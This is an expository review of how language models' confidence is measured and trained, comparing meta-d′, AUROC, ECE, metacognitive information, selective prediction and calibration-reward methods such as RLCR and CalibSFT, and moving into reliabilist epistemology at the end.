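Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, since people who rate their confidence in a memory or perceptual judgement also differ in how good their judgements are. They call the judgement the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use an extreme case to explain why performance on the two tasks is linked. Someone who guesses between two options without any evidence is right half the time. No rating can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so even a person with excellent insight would have an AUROC of 0.5.

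Signal detection theory turns this link into a number. On each trial, one of two stimuli, S1 or S2, produces an internal response x. The theory assumes that x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 for each stimulus, and that the person answers "S2" when x exceeds some criterion. The distance between the two means is the person's sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"). An experimenter can estimate it from the answers alone:

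d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of S2 trials answered "S2", the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 trials answered "S2", and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the person favours neither answer, 70% accuracy gives a d′ of 1.05, and 95% accuracy gives 3.29.

An ideal observer bases confidence on all the evidence behind the answer, so it is more confident the further x lies from the criterion. This determines the best possible ROC curve for each d′. With a continuous confidence scale and no bias, the ideal AUROC is about 0.67 at 70% accuracy and about 0.92 at 95%. The two-level predictor's AUROC of 0.74 exceeds the limit for 70% accuracy because its questions differ in difficulty, whereas the calculation assumes that all trials are equally hard. A model that can distinguish hard questions from easy ones has information that this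 ideal observer lacks.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. It has the same unit as d′, so the two can be compared as a ratio, meta-d′/d′, which measures metacognitive efficiency. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person rates confidence. If two models both have an AUROC of 0.67 on a two-choice task, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 95%, their ratios differ. The first model's ratio is 1, since no better confidence was possible, and the second's is 1.05/3.29, or 0.32.

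The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is small, and it can't distinguish an observer with noisy evidence from one whose standard for "high confidence" drifts from trial to trial. It also depends somewhat on task performance. Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) and found that this dependence is weak for the ratio but strong for all the traditional measures.

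Servajean and Servajean applied the method to three language models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three tasks: classifying sentences as positive or negative, identifying whether they came from speech or writing, and detecting whether a "the" had been deleted. Each model classified 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, rating its confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer.

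| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
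| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios are clearly below 1, so each model's confidence did not reflect all the evidence behind its answers. AUROC and the ratio mostly ranked the models the same way within a task, but they disagreed across tasks. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 on positive and negative sentences to 0.73 on speech and writing, while its ratio stayed at about 0.86. The fall in AUROC implies that GPT-5 had less insight into its own answers on the second task, whereas the stable ratio implies that the task was harder and its insight was unchanged. Across the nine conditions, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′.

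In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the conflict, so it shows that reversals can happen but not that they are common.

Some of the drop in AUROC between tasks probably reflects how the models used the five-point scale rather than their task ability. They used the whole scale only in the first task, and Mistral used essentially two points in the others. AUROC counts ties as half, so a coarse scale pulls it towards 0.5, while fitting meta-d′ takes the number of levels into account.

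### Open questions and metacognitive information

Most questions people ask a language model don't have just two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean say that one can still apply meta-d′ by relabelling responses as "correct" and "incorrect", though some of its assumptions may then fail. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the ratio meta-d′/d′ is undefined for open questions, because d′ measures how well someone tells S1 from S2, and a model asked to name a river makes no such choice. If a researcher treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and the confidence levels as the responses, both d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 mostly reflect unequal variances.

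This objection seems right. The ratio is informative because it compares two separate performances, and an open question supplies data on only one of them in the required form. Cacioli uses mutual information instead, following a proposal by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before one sees the confidence. I is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing the confidence. In the running example, H is 0.881 bits. Seeing the two-level predictor's confidence reduces this to 0.735 bits on average, so the measure, I/H, is (0.881 − 0.735)/0.881 = 0.17. It is 0 for the base-rate predictor and 1 for both the compressed and the reversed predictor.

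Metacognitive information equals the resolution term of the logarithmic score divided by the uncertainty term, H, so it ignores the order of the signal's values and depends on the success rate. Cacioli presents the division by H as an adjustment for the success rate that AUROC lacks, but the adjustment is only partial. For the signal that marks 80% of right and 20% of wrong answers as "high", the measure falls from 0.28 at 50% accuracy to 0.20 at 95%. It also doesn't compare the model's performance on open questions with that of an ideal observer of the same ability, as the ratio does for two-choice tasks.

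Cacioli tested four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The corrected results at a temperature of 1 are as follows.

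| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The first two versions of Cacioli's paper reported a more striking result. In the second version, ranking the models by metacognitive information exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy, with Mistral last on accuracy and first on metacognitive information. Much of this pattern came from an error in the automatic scoring. The program accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or closely as a string, so it often rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgements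 showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

The third version, from July 2026, also accepts an answer that contains a listed answer as a continuous run of words. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, while its metacognitive information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on Natural Questions. Even the original correlation was weak evidence, because four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24.

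Scoring errors of this kind can bias results as well as add noise. If a program rejects long answers, and long answers also tend to have higher or lower average log-probabilities, confidence will appear to track correctness when it partly tracks length. This may be why Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 with the correction. The new scoring still makes errors. In a further check of 630 answers, people judged 18.4% of those it still rejected to be correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences in the table mean little. Cacioli describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets, although Mistral has the lowest reported value on Natural Questions.

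Some of the results held after the correction. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. Gemma-2's metacognitive information ranged from 0.079 on science and technology to 0.275 on popular culture. Raising the temperature lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed metacognitive information, except in Llama-3-8B-Base.

### Gains from abstention

Discrimination is useful when a system can decline to answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk as the error rate on those. Suppose the system answers only the 50 highest-confidence questions in the running example. With the base-rate predictor, it picks them at random and gets 70% right. It gets 90% right with the two-level predictor, 100% with the compressed one and 40% with the reversed one.

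Cacioli found that, at the same 50% coverage, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four models when they had to answer every question, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct was more accurate than Gemma-2 when each model could skip half of the questions.

The four models ranked in the same order by gain in accuracy as by metacognitive information. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because each gain compares a model with itself. But a less accurate model has more room to improve. With perfect ranking, Llama-3-8B-Base could have gained 47.8 points, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 41.6 and Gemma-2 37.3. They achieved about 55%, 59% and 47% of these possible gains, respectively. By this measure, Gemma-2 is still last of the three but the two Llama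 models swap places, so the perfect match partly reflects how much room each model had to improve.

A fixed coverage of 50% is arbitrary, and many papers average over all coverages. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks on the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on up to all of them. Lower is better. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) introduced AURC for this purpose and argued that AUROC is misleading when models differ even slightly in accuracy, and may encourage researchers to make a model less accurate to improve its AUROC.

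*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) responded with data from 523 image classifiers. AUROC and accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. The paper also objected that AURC can favour a model just for its accuracy. The compressed predictor in the running example ranks its answers perfectly and has an AURC of 0.052. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports the same confidence has no discrimination, yet its AURC is slightly better, at 0.050. AURC is a sensible guide to which system will make fewer errors, but it can't show whether a good score comes from accurate answers or from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones.

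These gains also depend on someone applying the threshold, because a model left to decide for itself may not use its own confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with increasing penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, but they didn't abstain when the penalties made that the better choice, and their average payoff became negative on two sets of very difficult questions. Servajean and Servajean had a more encouraging result with a different kind of choice. When the prompt described one of two possible answers as risky, GPT-5 became more reluctant to give it in all three tasks, and the other models did so in most cases.

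### A score that needs both size and order

A user who must choose a threshold t in advance needs confidence values that are ordered well and have the right size. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) builds its Behavioral Alignment Score around this decision. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it scores at least as well on average as abstaining when p is at least t. The user doesn't know p, so they accept the answer whenever the stated confidence s is at least t.

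The score averages the payoff over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with equal weight on each. For a right answer, users with thresholds up to s accept and earn 1, so the average is s. For a wrong one, the same users pay, and the average is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

If the true probability is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) · ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p. Reporting confidence honestly is therefore the best strategy, as it is under the Brier score.

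The base-rate predictor scores 0.34 and the two-level predictor 0.41, so a calibrated predictor scores lower without discrimination. The compressed predictor scores −0.38, worse than a model that never answers, because each error at 0.99 confidence subtracts 3.6 points. This score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The underconfident two-level predictor scores 0.35, just above the base-rate predictor, although their Brier scores are equal.

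The score's penalty for a wrong answer has no upper limit. It is 3.6 points at a confidence of 0.99, 5.9 at 0.999 and 8.2 at 0.9999. The penalty is infinite at exactly 1, so an evaluator has to cap the confidence below that, and the choice of cap can change the result considerably for a model that often reports certainty. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score for AI agents, notes that a single failure at near-certain confidence can dominate it.

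Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are older than the current frontier. All twelve scored above 0 on multiple-choice medical questions, but between −3.86 and −0.48 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost identical results on SimpleQA by the usual measures, with accuracies of 19.4% and 20.2%, ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688, and AURCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 and Mistral's model scored −1.26, because Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

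Wu and colleagues then recalibrated five of the models on SimpleQA, using separate questions to fit the correction. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015, and its score rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But a base-rate predictor for a model with 19.4% accuracy would also score 0.194 + 0.806 · ln(0.806) = 0.02. None of the other four models clearly beat its own base-rate predictor after recalibration either. Recalibration removed the penalty for overconfidence, but the resulting confidence estimates were only about as useful to a user as the model's average success rate.

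## What experiments on language models have found

In other experiments, models' confidence ranked answers well but was far too high, the reverse of Llama 3.3's recalibrated scores. Some training methods improve both calibration and discrimination. The results depend on how researchers obtain the confidence, what they train the model to do and which questions they test it on.

### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that discrimination can carry over to new tasks better than calibration does. Their P(IK) predictor takes only the question as input. They trained one version on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and Lambada. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

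| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

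On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.93, higher than on trivia. But its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version trained on arithmetic. The two versions' AUROCs differ by only 0.06, so most of the gap in Brier scores probably comes from calibration. In Kadavath and colleagues' calibration charts, the estimates on new tasks were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low, which supports this reading. On Lambada, the predictor failed at both discrimination and calibration. Its AUROC was 0.61, and its Brier score was far worse than that of a constant estimate of 0.5, which can't exceed 0.25.

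These AUROCs compare questions, not individual answers. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of 30 sampled answers were correct. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen unknown one. They summarized these tests with AUROC and the Brier score, not ECE.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" examines whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects what that particular model knows and not just how hard the question is. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt raised P(IK) from 18% to 78% for an obscure question about a state rodeo hall of fame. In a comparison of two models with roughly equal ability but different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

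With P(True), where the model judges a proposed answer, worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for the AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues could read their models' internal probabilities, but users of commercial models can often see only the text. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked five models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, common sense, symbolic reasoning, law and business ethics. Average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3 and 0.63 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on both measures, but its stated confidence was still only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

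GPT-4's results also varied between tasks in ways that a single measure would not have shown. On GSM8K, it had its highest AUROC, 0.81, but its worst ECE, 0.31. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, its ECE was only 0.11 but its AUROC was 0.57.

When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K was 93.6%, and it gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks good, but its AUROC must have been 0.5, because identical confidences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning reduced the calibration error by making the answers more accurate, without making the confidence any more informative.

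Xiong and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination by sampling several answers and using their agreement as the confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.55. With agreement among five answers, ECE fell to 0.06 and AUROC rose to 0.93. The AUROC gain was smaller on professional law, from 0.52 to 0.66.

Changing how sampled answers were combined could change calibration with almost no effect on discrimination. One method had GPT-4 list its best guesses several times, then fitted a probability for each answer to the order of the guesses. Across six datasets, its average ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for simple agreement among the samples, but the AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.67.

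Stated confidence seems to have become more informative since 2023. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it reasoned before answering and got 94.4% right, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. The confidence ratings of GPT-5, a larger model, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.87 in Servajean and Servajean's three tasks. Researchers now also often train models to state accurate confidence, whereas earlier work relied mostly on prompting.

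### Good ranking with poor calibration

Token probabilities can contain a good ranking even when they are badly miscalibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on seven tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all the allowed labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed

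confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 85.4% | 0.116 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.1% | 0.256 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 81.7% | 0.159 | 0.786 |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 77.3% | 0.111 | 0.792 |

The contrast is sharpest for the smaller Gemma 3 on TriviaQA. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.41, not much better than the 0.47 it would have had if it were always certain, yet its AUROC was 0.78. GLM-4, however, did well on both measures on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, with an ECE of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.83.

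On a set of yes/no questions, dividing by the total probability of the allowed labels raised the smaller Gemma 3's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.79, although Xie and colleagues report that ECE stayed similar. The division can change the ranking because the divisor differs from question to question.

Xie and colleagues found that most of the miscalibration came from confidence values clustering near 0 and 1, which makes it hard for a user to choose a threshold. They built a system that looked up documents for a TriviaQA question whenever Qwen3's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. Ranking questions by confidence was still useful, since looking up documents for the 25% with the lowest confidence raised accuracy by 9.1 points, about half the gain from doing so for every question.

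If a model's confidence ranks its answers well, rescaling that confidence after training can fix its calibration. Researchers use graded answers to fit an increasing function from confidence to success rate, then apply it to later answers. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate a model's confidence. For a yes/no judgement with probability p, it divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T. With T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.90 becomes 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues tested this value on models that looked badly miscalibrated because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same T largely corrected the models' calibration on three different tests. They did not report AUROC for this experiment.

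With more than two options, changing the temperature can alter how questions rank by the model's confidence, because temperature scaling depends on all the option probabilities. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.60 and divides the rest equally among three alternatives. On another question, it gives its answer 0.58 and a single alternative the remaining 0.42. With T = 2.5, the 0.60 falls to 0.38 and the 0.58 falls only to 0.53, so their order reverses. An increasing function of the top probability alone would keep the order.

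But rescaling can't improve a weak ranking. Xie and colleagues instead trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 further, comparing three methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct outputs, including correct yes/no judgements of its own answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model try several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. DPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

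| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both measures, which rescaling could not have done. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so we can't tell from this result how well the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

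On GSM8K, DPO improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.069 to 0.047, but worsened discrimination, lowering AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. If a model is always nearly certain, getting more answers right brings its success rate closer to its confidence. They describe both GRPO and DPO as making confidence less reliable, but both had a lower ECE than the original model, and GRPO's AUROC was essentially unchanged.

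### A reward for accurate confidence

The standard way to train a model to reason gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% right. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

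Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (c − z)²

At full confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence c equals p, and is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

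The reward needs both parts. With only the squared error, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues also show that some proper scoring rules can't replace the squared error. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer at a confidence of 0 would earn more than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

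The reward favours discrimination. In the running example, a model that is always certain gets an average reward of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 per question, the base-rate predictor gets 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, and the two-level predictor gets 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53. But an overconfident model can get more than two thirds of the improvement from 0.40 to 0.53 by lowering every confidence value to 0.70. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence statements from the reasoning process.

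Damani et al. and Wang et al. both tested RLCR. For each study, the table gives results on the kind of questions used in training and average results across other kinds.

| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
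| | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics benchmarks | Before training | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| | Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight other benchmarks | Before training | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| | Correctness reward | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |

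RLCR improved both measures in all four groups of tests, but the gain in discrimination on HotpotQA was fairly modest. The Brier score there was 0.21, while a model with 62.1% accuracy would score 0.235 by giving 62.1% confidence on every question. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions. A model can notice that evidence is missing, so discrimination may have been easier to learn here than on questions that depend on memory.

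The same experiment contains another case of good ranking with poor calibration. Damani and colleagues measured the confidence of the model trained only for correctness by averaging the probabilities of its answer's tokens. This measure had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69, but its ECE was 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so almost all the answer's tokens had a high probability when it wrote them.

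RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Damani and colleagues report ECE and the Brier score for this comparison but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much the analysis helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

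### Calibration gains without better ranking

Wang and colleagues also tracked both measures while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR and two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. With all three methods, calibration improved (ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14) but discrimination worsened (AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68).

This seems to conflict with their benchmark results, where RLCR raised the average AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the training curves come from training questions, part of the reason may be how those questions were selected. The procedure discards any question the model gets right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. Benchmarks still contain such questions, and answers are easier to rank when some questions are very easy and others are nearly impossible.

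One benchmark, MinervaMath, does show the pattern from the training curves. RLCR cut ECE there by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23, while AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.62. The model's confidence also adjusted too little between Math500 and MinervaMath, which is harder. It was underconfident on Math500, where mean confidence was about 84% and accuracy was 90.8%, and overconfident on MinervaMath, where mean confidence was about 75% and accuracy was 51.8%.

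Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values that models use before this training. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models. All three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly gave a few high values, even when they were wrong.

Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the model tries. For one type of answer, let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence value i, let uᵢ be the expected reward for doing so, and let J be the average reward over all the values. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for value i is

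πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

A confidence value the model rarely states gets a weak training signal, even if it would earn a much better reward. Suppose an answer is right half the time, and the model gives a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.50 in the other 1%. Training pushes the model towards 0.50, but the push would be about 25 times as strong if the model stated each value half the time. In practice, the model moves back and forth between a few values it already uses often, which can correct its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

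Language models tend to state their confidence using a few round numbers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence usually fell between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of 5, and suggested that models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence. After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B still gave one of its three most common values in 68% of its responses, averaged across mathematics benchmarks. With another method, C3RL, which uses whole numbers from 0 to 9, a single value accounted for 83% of responses.

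Giving many answers the same confidence limits AUROC because each tied pair counts only half. Suppose a model states 0.95 for 60 of the 70 right answers in the running example and for 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 2,100 pairs, 1,200 are ties. Even if the model ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC can't exceed (900 + 600)/2,100, or about 0.71.

### Supervised training before the reward

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question. If q is the share of these that are right, and z is 1 or 0 depending on whether a particular response is right, the target confidence for that response is

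c* = 0.5q + 0.5z

For a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average target is 0.7 · 0.85 + 0.3 · 0.35 = 0.70, which matches the success rate. The target thus reflects the question's difficulty and still differs between right and wrong responses.

A smaller experiment on the mathematics benchmarks tested other weights. The AUROC was 0.73 with the success rate alone as the target, 0.68 with correctness alone, and 0.80 with an equal mixture of the two, which also had the lowest Brier score. A weight of 0.5 is the largest weight on the success rate that guarantees every right response a higher target than every wrong one. With a weight of 0.75, for example, a right response to a question with a 10% success rate would have a target of 0.33, and a wrong response to one with a 90% success rate would have a target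 of 0.68.

The model answered many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so 61% of the original confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore chose equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained the model to give the target confidence for all of these responses, but to reproduce the reasoning and answer only when the response was right, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

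They then applied RLCR and four other confidence-training methods, with and without CalibSFT beforehand, and tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks. CalibSFT improved average ECE and average AUROC for all five methods, on both the eight mathematics benchmarks and the eight others. Adding it to RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On the other benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Accuracy rose slightly on average. On MinervaMath, where RLCR alone had barely improved discrimination, adding CalibSFT raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73.

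When Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR and DCPO experiments with three random seeds, the improvements were much larger than the variation between runs. Although the averages improved, ECE fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. Wang and colleagues, Damani and colleagues and Xie and colleagues all trained models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

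Damani and colleagues had found a similar benefit from supervised training. Before RLCR on mathematics, they trained a version of their model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. It also reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%, a drop that Wang and colleagues' method seems to avoid.

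Supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't always improve discrimination. On the eight benchmarks outside mathematics, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became much less overconfident, but its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71.

A model can discriminate well with only a few confidence values if right and wrong answers tend to get different ones, so a narrow range of values can't be the whole explanation for weak discrimination. When Wang and colleagues did the supervised training without balancing the targets, the resulting model used just three values, mostly close to 0 or 1, for 92% of its responses. Its AUROC was 0.82, slightly higher than the balanced version's 0.80. When they prepared a model with CalibSFT and let it state only "low", "medium" or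 "high" confidence after RLCR, its AUROC on mathematics was still 0.80, compared with 0.86 for confidence to two decimal places. The models they started from gave high values to both right and wrong answers.

Choosing a training method by calibration alone can favour the model with weaker discrimination. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, DCPO without CalibSFT had an ECE of only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.59. Its accuracy was 83.5%, and its Brier score of 0.133 was barely better than the 0.138 it would have got by giving every answer 83.5% confidence. Adding CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.76, but it also raised the ECE to 0.14 and the Brier score to 0.165, and accuracy fell to 80.4%. The confidence values from the model with CalibSFT are a better guide to which answers a user should check, but they would need rescaling before they could be read as probabilities.

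## Reliabilist accounts of justified credence

Some training methods produce language models whose confidence is well calibrated but barely separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Philosophers have asked whether a person's credence is justified if it is calibrated but ignores differences between cases. Reliabilists have given the most detailed answers.

### Reliabilism and degrees of belief

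Reliabilism holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how it came about. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produces or sustains it. A process is reliable if it tends to yield far more true beliefs than false ones, as looking carefully in good light does, unlike wishful thinking.

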